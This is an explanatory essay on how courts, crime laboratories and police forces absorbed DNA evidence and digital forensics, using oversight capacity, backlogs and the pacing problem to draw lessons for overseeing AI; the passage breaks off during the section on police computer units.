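# How quickly professions have absorbed new technical fields, and what that implies for AI oversight

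## What it means for overseers to catch up with a technology

Overseeing a technology means checking whether the people who build, sell or use it do so safely, honestly and within the law. A judge does some of this work when deciding whether a jury may hear a new kind of scientific evidence. Police examiners, bank supervisors, safety inspectors and auditors do much of the rest. The technology usually arrives before these overseers understand it, so they have to learn to judge it while already handling cases that involve it.

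Courts took years to catch up with DNA evidence, as did police forces with computer crime and financial supervisors with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. That record raises the question of whether human oversight can keep pace with artificial intelligence, whose capabilities now change from month to month. US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, several hundred of them "high-impact". Caputo (2026) points out in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the government was shrinking its expert workforce at the same time.

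History can help only if "catching up" has a definite meaning. People use the phrase for a new statute, a new police unit, a cleared backlog of cases, or a general feeling that the authorities know what they are doing, and these can come a generation apart.

### Capacity, load and lag

*Oversight capacity* is the amount of competent checking that a profession or public body can do in a year, given its people, tools, access and legal powers. A town with two restaurant inspectors who each complete 200 visits a year has a capacity of 400 visits. Those 200 visits are each inspector's *output per overseer*, which better tools can raise. *Oversight load* is the amount of checking that the technology in use requires in a year. If the town has 500 restaurants and each is due one visit a year, its load is 500 visits. The town therefore falls 100 visits further behind every year, even if its inspectors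 do every visit well.

Capacity requires more than skill. An inspector who can recognise spoiled fish cannot check for it if the owner is allowed to refuse entry. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies have managed environmental and safety hazards, similarly divides the ability to intervene into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. An oversight body can be strong in some of these and lack others entirely.

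*Absorption lag* is the time between a technology's first consequential use and a stated milestone in the overseers' ability to judge it. If a town's first sushi bar opened in 1990 and the town's inspectors agreed on a standard for raw fish in 1996, the lag to that milestone is six years.

Forecasts from past lags use a *base rate*, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. If seven of the last ten kitchen renovations on a street overran, the base rate of overruns is 70 per cent. The *reference class* is the set of past cases the forecaster judges comparable enough to use, here the ten renovations on that street rather than every building project in the country. Some cases will be unfinished, and statisticians call these *censored* because they give only a minimum duration. A renovation still under way after eight months will take at least eight months.

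### Five milestones

Measuring how long overseers took to catch up with a technology requires choosing which event counts as catching up. Five such events recur in the history of oversight. For each, one kind of evidence would be enough to establish whether it has happened, but people often accept a weaker kind.

| Milestone | What it means | Evidence that counts | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
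| First consequential use | Someone relies on the technology where the stakes are real | A dated trial, trade, loss or injury | A laboratory demonstration |
| First dedicated specialists | A body employs people whose main job is to check the technology | Named posts with a budget | An enthusiast who does it on the side |
| Agreed standards | Specialists share a written way to tell good work from bad | Separate organisations use the same published method | One laboratory's own manual |
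| Binding duty | A law or rule obliges someone to meet the standards and empowers someone to check | A rule in force and a named body with powers to inspect or punish | A voluntary code, or a bill before parliament |
| Adequate capacity | Yearly checking keeps up with the yearly load, so that the backlog stops growing | Several years of figures for cases received and completed | A single clearance drive, or a backlog that shrank because the body began refusing cases |

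The choice of milestone can change the catch-up date by decades. In an invented example, a police force founds a computer unit in a year when 1,000 seized devices need examination and the unit can examine 200. Each year the backlog grows by the load minus the capacity. Suppose the load grows by 10 per cent a year and capacity by 20 per cent. If L and C are the starting load and capacity, and g and h their growth rates, capacity matches load after ln(L/C) ÷ ln((1+h)/(1+g)) years, which is about eighteen and a half years in this case. By then some 20,000 devices are waiting, more than three years' work for the expanded unit. Doubling the unit's starting capacity would bring the date forward by about eight years. If load and capacity grew at the same rate, capacity would never match load.

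The same force's lag is therefore nearly zero if success means founding the unit, and two decades if it means the backlog has stopped growing.

Legal milestones can be just as far apart. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces the history of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to target people who break into computers. The Act also forbade users to "exceed authorized access", and a 1996 amendment extended it to practically every machine on the internet. On one reading, an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy now broke a federal anti-hacking law. Lower courts disagreed about that reading for decades. The Supreme Court first took up the Act in 2021, thirty-five years after it passed, in a case about a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons. The Court held by six votes to three that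 misusing information one is entitled to see does not violate the Act. The milestones also need not arrive in the order of the table, since a legislature can write a binding rule long before people agree on what it should mean.

### Who has to learn

Practitioners, such as a detective who seizes a phone or a trader who prices a contract, use the technology in their own work. Specialists check what the practitioners produce. Generalists, such as judges, legislators and senior managers, make the decisions that bind everyone else and rely on specialists for the technical part. These groups learn different things at different speeds.

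American lawyers had two treatises on railway law by 1858, according to *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007). It took Congress about three more decades, until 1887, to create the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Caputo describes as the first modern federal regulatory agency. Congress had this expert body set railway rates because judges and legislators could not do so quickly or knowledgeably enough.

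Generalists rarely master the field, but they have to decide anyway. Andrew Askland's introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) explains that their ignorance does harm because judges, legislators and regulators all apply principles to facts. They can't choose a suitable principle, or apply one well, if they misunderstand the facts. They usually rely on someone else's judgment instead. Justice John Paul Stevens said "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" when the Supreme Court deliberated over *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air-pollution rules.

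Caputo calls the underlying problem the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs experts to deal with complex technology, but the more expert its decisions become, the less the courts, Congress and the public can follow them. American law has responded by making agencies keep a record, give reasons and disclose their information, so that a judge can review a decision without redoing the science. The judge then mostly reviews procedure, and following that procedure takes up much of the specialists' time. A recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. The procedure also doesn't establish whether generalists can tell a good specialist from a bad one. DNA evidence exposed this weakness when courts admitted it before they could judge it.

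### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the problem of slow overseers the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as one in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Marchant's earlier chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, court cases drag on, and rulemaking "ossifies", a term administrative lawyers use for the pile-up of analyses and reviews that an agency must complete before it can issue or change a rule. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules.

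The Delaney Clause, a US food law passed in 1958, is an example of an obsolete rule. It banned any additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. The agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts would not let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. By then, specialists had understood the problem for decades but lacked the legal power to act on it.

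Overseers can also lack expertise and authority at the same time. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 Brookings commentary, warned that the speed of AI could outstrip the US federal government's expertise and authority. It called this the Red Queen problem, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

However, the claim that the pacing problem is a general pattern rests heavily on examples. Examples of delay are easy to collect, and few people write articles about old statutes that coped with new technology.

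### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a different explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires that somebody know the harms exist or are coming, and that somebody be able to change the technology. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

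Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to alter, but no one could have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then so much else depended on cars that they were hard to change. The pacing problem comes from slow institutions, but on Collingridge's account even a quick, well-staffed regulator would struggle, because the knowledge it needs does not exist yet.

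Collingridge still thought some control was possible. He recommended making "corrigible" decisions, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it easily. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but overlook much of his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open, managing how a technology becomes entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic.

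Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a problem with the remedy. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much of it to pay for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy answered by denying that ignorance is total. The consequences of an electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908, and most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

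Experience since 1980 supports Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of it and rejects the extreme version of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. Regulation often lagged, and industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but they did eventually do so. Control worked best where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with exhaust gases, and where operators could build precautions into a small number of well-run facilities, as in nuclear power and aviation. By its own account, the article generalizes broadly, and it counts late control as a success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Its harder cases include "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a fair description of general-purpose AI.

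### Does the law really lag?

Some legal scholars think it is wrong to describe law as racing to keep up with technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, observed that people who say the law cannot keep up seldom define keeping up, and that existing law already covers most inventions. Killing someone with a high-technology device is still murder, and a new model of car is subject to the existing rules of the road. When it is unclear how the law applies, a court must still rule, so judge-made law adapts case by case. In 1955, for example, an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex fell under the rule for post or the rule for telephone. It applied the telephone rule because telex is also instantaneous, which settled the point without a statute.

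Bennett Moses's 2007 article adds that the race metaphor treats law and technology as objects whose progress can be measured. The article instead lists four problems that a new technology may cause, at least one of which must be present for the law to be behind: a need for special rules, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that now cover too much or too little, and rules whose original reason has disappeared.

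Others go further and defend delay. Dickinson argues that general laws on fraud, negligence and contract can handle almost anything, and that legislators who try to keep up with a technology tend to entrench incumbents and produce brittle statutes like the 1986 computer law. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, warns that rewriting the rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* describes some of the lag as planned, because regulators wait until they understand what they are regulating.

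These are good reasons not to measure catching up by the date of a new statute, but they are much weaker evidence that overseers are competent. "Fraud is still fraud," Dickinson writes, but someone has to be able to find it on an encrypted disk or inside a pricing model. General laws may even be harder to apply than detailed rules. An inspector with a detailed rule knows what to look for, whereas a judge applying a standard of reasonable care has to work out, in each case, what a careful engineer would have done.

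The defence of waiting complicates any attempt to turn past lags into base rates. A base rate for learning should include the time a regulator spends studying a technology before writing a rule, but not the last decades of the Delaney Clause, when specialists already understood the science and were waiting for Congress. A forecaster who works from dates alone will count both, and so make professions look slower to learn than they were.

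## DNA evidence in the courts

American criminal courts began hearing DNA evidence in 1987, when hardly anyone in a courtroom could tell a sound test from an unsound one. Scientists and judges took about nine years to settle how to state the strength of a match. Crime laboratories also had trouble keeping up with demand, and in 2020, thirty-three years after the first trial, they still received more DNA work than they completed.

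### From a match to a probability

In the 1980s, forensic laboratories compared people's DNA at a few places where a short sequence repeats and the number of repeats varies widely from person to person. An enzyme cut the DNA into fragments, an electric current sorted them by length, and radioactive probes made the fragments from those places show up as dark bands on film. An examiner compared the bands from the crime scene with the suspect's and declared a match if they lined up closely enough.

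A DNA match means little without an estimate of how many other people would also match. Laboratories made this estimate by multiplying frequencies, a method called the *product rule*. They compared chosen places in the DNA, called *markers*. Each marker comes in several versions, and a person inherits one version from each parent. If two different versions have frequencies p and q in the population, the proportion of people who carry both is about 2pq. If a suspect carries one version with a frequency of 10 per cent and another with a frequency of 5 per cent, then 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01, so one person in 100 has that pair. With four such markers, the laboratory would multiply the four frequencies of 0.01 together and report that one person in 100 million would match by chance.

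The rule assumes that versions pair up at random and that the markers vary independently. Both assumptions can fail in a population made up of groups whose members mostly marry within the group. If every version in the example were twice as common in the suspect's own community, the chance of a match there would be 256 times higher, or about one in 390,000. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the laboratory mixed up two samples.

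Checking such a figure therefore requires knowledge of molecular biology, population genetics and the particular laboratory's practices. Few witnesses had all three. The National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992), a report by a committee of scientists and lawyers, noted that courts often let experts on DNA typing testify about every theory behind it, including those they knew only as generalists.

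### *Frye* and *Daubert*

American judges use two main tests to decide whether a jury may hear a new kind of scientific evidence. The older one comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit the result of an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, the side offering the evidence must show that scientists in the relevant field generally accept the theory and the method.

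The other test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. The Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. A judge now has to decide whether the method is sound by asking whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, and how often it goes wrong. General acceptance still counts, but a judge can admit evidence without it. States choose their own test, and many had used something close to *Daubert* before 1993.

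*Frye* requires a judge only to find out what scientists think, but a judge who knows no science must still decide which scientists to ask. Molecular biologists accepted DNA typing early, while some population geneticists objected to the arithmetic. *Daubert* requires more of the judge, and Chief Justice Rehnquist worried in a partial dissent that it would turn judges into "amateur scientists". Judges can appoint neutral experts, but the National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) cites surveys showing that they rarely do. They usually learn the science from the experts the two sides bring.

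### Quick admission

In the first trials that involved DNA, only one side presented evidence about it. Two companies, Cellmark and Lifecodes, began selling DNA tests in the United States in 1986, according to the National Institute of Justice's *NIJ Training Course for Forensic DNA Officers of the Court*. The next year a Florida court convicted Tommy Lee Andrews of sexual assault with the help of a Lifecodes test. The prosecution called three scientific witnesses, two of whom worked for a private testing laboratory, and the defence called none. When Andrews appealed, the court accepted testimony that a mistake in the test would produce no result rather than a wrong one.

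In Virginia, three prosecution experts gave similar testimony in *Spencer v. Commonwealth*, again with no defence expert to challenge them, and the trial court accepted that false matches could not happen. But by November 1989 one testing company had admitted to falsely identifying two of 44 samples in a test run by California's crime laboratory directors. Two errors are too few to establish an error rate, but even one false match in a thousand tests would matter far more to a defendant than a one-in-100-million chance of a coincidental match.

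Defence lawyers had the most obvious gap in expertise, because they did not know what to ask or whom to call. The laboratories had a gap too, because they were applying methods from medical genetics, where samples are fresh and plentiful, to stains that were old, small and dirty. The National Research Council's 1992 report records that the defence in *Andrews* never raised this difference.

### *People v. Castro*

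The first serious challenge to DNA evidence came in New York in 1989. Prosecutors said that blood on Joseph Castro's watch came from a woman he had killed. This time the defence found eminent scientists to testify, and the hearing on whether to admit the evidence became the first to examine the science of DNA typing thoroughly. Partway through, experts who had testified for opposing sides met without the lawyers and agreed that the laboratory's data did not support a match.

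The court held that scientists generally accepted both the theory of DNA typing and its forensic use, but that the laboratory had done this test badly. The film showed extra bands that the laboratory had dismissed without proper follow-up tests, and its population data could not support the odds it reported. The judge barred the claim that the blood matched the victim's but allowed evidence that it was not Castro's own. Under *Castro*, judges also had to consider how well the laboratory had done the test in the case before them, but only a minority of courts followed the decision.

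Two pairs of cases suggest that the admission of DNA evidence depended heavily on who testified. Later in 1989, in *State v. Schwartz*, Minnesota's supreme court excluded results from a laboratory that would not disclose its data and methods. In *Cobey v. State*, a Maryland appeals court admitted evidence from the same laboratory, and was impressed that no expert had contradicted the prosecution's. In Ohio, a federal magistrate found the FBI's methods acceptable in *United States v. Yee*. An Arizona judge then studied the transcripts of that hearing and a second one, in which four more defence experts had criticised the FBI, and refused to admit the evidence. The comparison is imperfect, since Minnesota already restricted the use of probabilities at trial. Still, judges who saw much the same science reached opposite conclusions, and in both pairs the court that heard less criticism admitted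 the evidence.

Most courts continued to admit DNA evidence. By 1991, judges in more than 40 states had held hundreds of *Frye* hearings on it, and the overwhelming majority let the jury hear the results.

### The dispute over population statistics

After *Castro*, the laboratories tightened their procedures, and the argument moved to the product rule. In *Caldwell v. State*, a Georgia death-penalty case decided in 1990, a laboratory put the odds of a chance match at one in 24 million. Ten experts testified, but only one, a defence witness, had examined the laboratory's population data, and he said the data did not fit the assumptions behind the calculation. Georgia's supreme court rejected the figure but approved another method of calculating the odds, mistakenly believing that it did not depend on population theory. Six months later, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected odds of one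 in 59 million, saying that the process behind them showed a "lack of inherent rationality".

Judges struggled with DNA evidence, but the specialists also lacked knowledge. In the early 1990s, geneticists had little data on how much marker frequencies varied among groups within the broad racial categories that laboratories used. Some thought this variation could make the calculated odds of a chance match badly wrong, while others thought it hardly mattered, and nobody could yet prove either view.

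The 1992 report proposed a deliberately cautious method, the *ceiling principle*, to allow for this ignorance. A laboratory would look up the frequency of each version of a marker in several populations and use the highest, with a minimum of 10 per cent for the time being. In the earlier example, this would raise the 5 per cent frequency to 10 per cent and change the odds from one in 100 million to about one in 6 million, which is still strong evidence.

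The compromise prolonged the dispute. The report had described a "substantial controversy" among population geneticists, and courts that followed *Frye* took this as proof that scientists did not generally accept the calculation. Prosecutors and defendants also applied the ceiling principle differently and got very different numbers. Meanwhile, geneticists collected the missing data, which showed that the variation among groups made little difference. Many court opinions lagged behind this research, according to the National Research Council's 1996 report. Some judges even reasoned that shifts in scientific opinion were irrelevant under *Frye* as long as respected scientists still objected.

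By 1994 two of the leading opponents, an FBI scientist and a defence expert from *Castro*, had jointly declared the dispute over. The 1996 report confirmed that the product rule was valid with modest corrections and called the ceiling principle unnecessarily conservative. From roughly 1990 to 1994, therefore, the delay came from scientists still working out the answer, and training judges would not have sped that up. The rest of the delay came from courts catching up with the science.

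By 1991 Louisiana, Maryland, Minnesota, Virginia and Washington had already passed laws recognising DNA evidence in criminal trials. Minnesota's law admitted such evidence without requiring expert testimony that the method was reliable, and specifically allowed the disputed statistics.

### Standards and a national database

Laboratories began to write common rules in 1989, the year of *Castro*, through a technical working group of forensic scientists formed around the FBI. Congress gave the effort legal force with the DNA Identification Act of 1994, which authorised a national database of DNA profiles and required the FBI to set up an advisory board on quality. The board finished its recommendations in February 1997. In 1998 the FBI put its quality standards into effect and opened the database, which lets laboratories across the country search each other's profiles. The standards bind laboratories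 that contribute to the database or take federal DNA grants. This covers most public laboratories, but not every expert whose results come before a jury.

Specialists had a forum for common standards within two years of Andrews's trial and a binding duty to follow such standards within eleven. Laboratories adopted guidelines before the law required them to, and by 1998, 99 per cent of public DNA laboratories said they followed those of the working group or the advisory board.

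Laboratories were slower to adopt blind proficiency tests, in which the examiner does not know that a sample is a test. The 1992 report had recommended these tests and the disclosure of the resulting error rates to juries. *Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2002* (Peterson and Hickman, 2005) found that 97 per cent of crime laboratories of all kinds did some proficiency testing, but only 26 per cent of those used blind tests.

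### Two counts of the laboratories

Once courts trusted DNA evidence, police sent more of it to laboratories. *Survey of DNA Crime Laboratories, 2001* (Steadman, 2002) compared the results of surveys of public DNA laboratories that the US Bureau of Justice Statistics conducted in 1998 and 2001. The surveys distinguished *casework* (evidence from crimes under investigation) from samples that states take from convicted offenders for the database.

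| | 1997 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 20,793 | 31,394 | +51% |
| Cases analysed | 14,289 | 24,790 | +73% |
| Cases in backlog at year's end | 6,800 | 15,981 | +135% |
| Offender samples received | 115,681 | 177,184 | +53% |
| Offender samples analysed | 44,810 | 148,347 | +231% |
| Offender samples in backlog | 286,819 | 265,329 | −7% |
| Full-time DNA staff | 672 | 893 | +33% |
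| Laboratories with a backlog | 69% | 81% | |
| Laboratories accredited | 56% | 63% | |

The median DNA laboratory had only five full-time staff in the first survey and six in the second. Steadman's first survey found that, to deal with their backlogs, 44 per cent of laboratories had hired people, 34 per cent were using overtime and 13 per cent were paying private laboratories. In a separate 2001 survey, 70 per cent of prosecutors' offices in large districts complained of excessive delays in getting DNA results.

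The figures are only approximate. Steadman's second report gives the case backlog as 16,081 in the text and 15,981 in the tables, the cases received in 1999 as both "almost 21,000" and "almost 25,000", and the staff total as both 893 and 897. More seriously, 98 laboratories gave staff numbers in the first survey and 110 in the second, so some of the apparent one-third increase in staff came from the extra laboratories. Staff per reporting laboratory rose by about 18 per cent, from 6.9 to 8.1.

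Laboratories handled offender samples much better than casework because the work is uniform. A technician processes the same kind of blood or saliva sample thousands of times, whereas a case may involve dozens of stained objects, and someone must decide which stains to test. Laboratories could therefore send offender samples out in bulk, and in 2000 they contracted 204,359 of them to private laboratories, but only 944 cases. Peterson and Hickman put the median price in 2002 at $30 for an offender sample and nearly $1,200 for a casework request.

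### When should the laboratories have caught up?

If the totals are accurate, staff grew by 9.9 per cent a year, and cases analysed per employee rose from about 21 to about 28, or 9.3 per cent a year. Together these increased output by 20 per cent a year, with each contributing about half. If staff grew by only 18 per cent over the three years, higher output per person accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

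Better chemistry probably explains much of the rise in output per person. During the 1990s laboratories moved to a method that copies small amounts of DNA, which is quicker and works on smaller stains. By 2000 a commercial kit could copy all thirteen of the database's markers in one reaction. Overtime would also raise the number of cases per employee.

The backlog more than doubled even though the number of cases laboratories analysed grew faster than the 14.7 per cent yearly growth in cases received. The laboratories had started too far behind. They analysed 6,504 fewer cases than they received in 1997 and, after three years of rapid growth, 6,604 fewer in 2000.

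By the catch-up formula from the invented police unit, the gap should have lasted about five years, until 2005, given a load of 31,394 cases growing at 14.7 per cent and a capacity of 24,790 growing at 20.2 per cent. By then another 19,000 or so unanalysed cases would have piled up. The date is sensitive to small errors: rounding the case totals to the nearest thousand shortens the gap to between three and four years. The medians, which depend less on how many laboratories replied, also imply about five years. The median number of cases received rose from 221 to 244, and the median number analysed rose from 130 to 176.

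### What happened instead

Later counts use requests as the unit. Each request is one submission of evidence, and a case may produce several. The wait that counts as a backlog also rose from 15 days to 30. Even so, the numbers received and completed can be compared within each year. *Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2005* (Durose, 2008) gives figures for the year in which the two lines should have met, and *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) covers later years.

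| Year | Unit | Received | Completed | Completed ÷ received | Backlog at year's end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cases | 31,394 | 24,790 | 79% | 15,981 | Steadman |
| 2002 | DNA requests | 60,887 | 41,592 | 68% | 48,811 | Peterson and Hickman |
| 2005 | DNA requests, median laboratory | 337 | 265 | 79% | 152 | Durose |
| 2009 | Requests, including screening of stains | 260,000 | 239,000 | 92% | 103,500 | Brooks |
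| 2014 | Same | 333,000 | 296,000 | 89% | 107,800 | Brooks |
| 2020 | Same | 339,000 | 318,000 | 94% | 126,100 | Brooks |

DNA laboratories fell further behind demand in 2005. The median laboratory began the year with a backlog of 86 requests and ended it with 152. One reason is that hiring slowed. In 67 laboratories that reported in both 2002 and 2005, the number of DNA examiners rose by only 5 per cent over that period. Laboratories estimated in 2005 that they would need 73 per cent more examiners to finish every request within 30 days.

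Demand also kept growing. The National Institute of Justice's *DNA Casework* reports that between 2005 and 2008 laboratories added enough capacity to meet only about 45 per cent of the increase in work. The institute's *Making Sense of DNA Backlogs, 2012* (2013) reports that from 2009 to 2011 they processed 10 per cent more cases while demand rose by 16.4 per cent. Part of this demand came from new laws. California's voters voted in 2004 to require samples from everyone convicted of a felony and from some people who had only been arrested. At the end of 2005, the state's data bank had about 235,000 samples waiting.

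Federal funding helped laboratories but did not eliminate their DNA backlogs. *DNA Evidence* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the casework backlog at state and local laboratories rose from about 91,000 requests in 2011 to 169,000 in 2017. By then, the Justice Department had awarded nearly $1 billion since 2004 to expand laboratories and reduce backlogs. The backlog fell by about 1,200 requests in 2014 but grew by more than 28,000 the next year, so a forecaster using data only through 2014 could have wrongly concluded that the laboratories had caught up.

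Laboratories may have been close to adequate capacity by 2020, but the evidence is less clear than for 2017. The backlog Brooks reports for 2020 is well below the one GAO reports for 2017, but the two figures come from different data, and some laboratories suspended work during the pandemic. A completion rate of 94 per cent does not prove that the backlog was growing, because police withdraw some requests, for example when an investigation closes. On GAO's figures, laboratories had not reached adequate capacity in 2017, thirty years after *Andrews*, so DNA is a censored case for this milestone.

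Some laboratories have done much better. Connecticut's laboratory lost its accreditation in 2011 and at one point had a backlog of 12,000 cases, with waits of up to two and a half years. Hernández reports in *Forensic crime labs are buckling as new technology increases demand* that by mid-2025 the laboratory finished DNA cases in about 27 days. In Colorado, by contrast, the average wait for a sexual assault kit was then 570 days. The state was also dealing with charges that one of its DNA scientists had manipulated results over a thirty-year career. Oregon had stopped testing DNA from property crimes until it cleared its sexual assault kits, so its backlog shrank partly because it was accepting less work.

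These counts all measure how much testing the laboratories could do. They do not include the people able to challenge a laboratory's result in court, and that expertise was missing in *Andrews*.

### Software for mixed samples

That expertise became scarce again when laboratories began testing mixtures. A swab from a door handle or a gun may hold DNA from several people in unequal amounts. Three people can contribute up to six versions of each marker, some of them shared, and a person who left only a few cells may be missing at some markers. The product rule gives the odds for one person's complete profile, so it cannot by itself handle a mixture.

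Laboratories now use *probabilistic genotyping* software, the best-known programs being STRmix and TrueAllele. The software weights many possible combinations of contributors' profiles by how well each would explain the signals the instrument recorded. It then calculates a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed, divided by the probability if the suspect did not. A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed, not that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to one. The ratio also depends on modelling choices, such as how many contributors to assume, so two well-made programs can give different results. In a New York murder case in 2016, STRmix linked the suspect to a sample, but TrueAllele's result for the same sample was inconclusive.

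That year the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside scientists advising the White House, reviewed the field in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It concluded that DNA analysis of samples from a single person was scientifically valid and that examiners' older, more subjective ways of interpreting complex mixtures were not. It considered the software promising, but the published tests supported it only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. The programs' developers had run most of those tests, and PCAST asked for independent ones.

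More evidence followed, though much of it again came from developers and users. In 2018 STRmix's developers and 31 laboratories published results for more than 2,800 mixtures of three to six people, reporting that the program performed well on mixtures beyond PCAST's limits. But in a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data for an outsider to judge how reliable mixture interpretation was in a given kind of case.

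Courts have mostly admitted the software. In a federal gun case in Michigan, the suspect had supposedly contributed only 7 per cent of a three-person mixture, well below PCAST's threshold. The trial judge appointed two neutral experts, a rare step, and excluded the result after they disagreed. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2021, citing the tests and peer-reviewed studies behind STRmix, the program used in the case. The same year, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of another program, TrueAllele, to let a defence team inspect its source code, thirty-two years after Minnesota's court objected to a laboratory's secrecy in *Schwartz*.

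Laboratories have adopted probabilistic genotyping while these arguments continue. Brooks found that 46 per cent of the laboratories doing forensic biology used it in 2020. Members of Congress proposed federal testing standards for forensic software as early as 2019, but no such bill had become law by the end of 2025. A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence, open for public comment until February 2026, would apply only where no expert testifies. It would therefore usually not cover DNA software, because an analyst normally presents the results.

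## Computer crime units and digital forensics

Most police forces were seizing computers before they had anyone who could examine them. DNA testing, by contrast, came to the courts from laboratories that already employed scientists. Police chiefs put the few officers who understood computers into small units, an arrangement that worked while only a handful of cases involved computers. Most investigations now involve a phone or a computer, and in England and Wales more than 20,000 seized devices are waiting for an examiner.

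### The first laws and the first units

Florida passed one of the first computer crime laws in 1978. Congress passed a narrow federal law in 1984 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. Britain acted only after a prosecution failed. In the mid-1980s Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen broke into Prestel, British Telecom's online information service, and got into Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors had no computer offence to charge them with, so they used the law on forgery. In 1988 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that this law did not cover what they had done. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990.

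These laws defined crimes but did not give the police anyone who could examine a disk. In 1984 the FBI began a programme for examining computer evidence, and its Computer Analysis and Response Team grew out of it. The team was operating under its own name by the early 1990s, though some histories date it to the start of the programme. London's Metropolitan Police set up a computer crime unit within its fraud squad in 1985, but Britain had no national unit until 2001.

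In *An Historical Perspective of Digital Evidence* (2002), Carrie Whitcomb, a forensic scientist who had worked for the US Postal Inspection Service, described an early case in which the service's laboratory received a computer as evidence and nobody there knew what to do with it. Forensic laboratories at the time had sections for fields such as fingerprints, handwriting and chemistry, and a computer didn't belong in any of them.

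In 1995, eleven years after the FBI started its computer forensics programme, the US Secret Service surveyed law enforcement agencies and found that 48 per cent had a computer forensic laboratory. But 70 per cent of the agencies did this work without a written procedures manual. At least 18 of every 48 laboratories therefore had no manual, even if every agency with a manual also had a laboratory.

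### Written procedures

A manual matters because a careless examiner can spoil the evidence. Switching on a computer alters some of its files, so the examiner connects the disk through a device that blocks any change to it, then copies everything on it. Software calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from all the data, for both the original and the copy. If even one character of the data differs, the two hashes will almost certainly differ too. The examiner searches the copy, including deleted files, which often stay on a disk until new data overwrites them. Phones are harder to examine because most lock and encrypt their contents, and a technique that opens one model may fail on another.

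The directors of the US federal crime laboratories set up a working group on digital evidence in 1998, much as DNA laboratories had done a decade earlier. The group published its first standards in 2000, asking every agency to keep written procedures, review them each year, and use methods that were generally accepted or supported by test data. In 2003 the accreditation board of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors recognised digital evidence as a discipline in which laboratories could seek accreditation.

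Digital forensics took sixteen years from the start of the FBI's programme to agree on standards, and nineteen to reach accreditation. DNA laboratories moved faster and had a binding duty within eleven years of the first trial. One likely reason is that DNA analysts came from a scientific tradition of written methods, while many early computer examiners were self-taught detectives. Defence lawyers may also have challenged computer examiners less, because a DNA match depends on a statistic they can attack, whereas an incriminating email seems to need no interpretation.

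### How small units became bottlenecks

While computer evidence was rare, it made sense to put everyone who understood it in one unit. The examiners shared expensive equipment and learned from each other's cases, and other officers only needed to know where to send the machine. Then phones and computers became common evidence in burglary, harassment and assault cases. Thousands of officers had never learned to handle these devices, so they sent them to the same few examiners.

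Suppose a police force investigates 20,000 cases a year, and 1 per cent of them involve a computer that needs examining. Its computer crime unit receives 200 devices. If the share of cases involving a device rises to 80 per cent, and detectives submit one device from a fifth of those cases, the unit receives 3,200 devices, 16 times as many, without any increase in crime.

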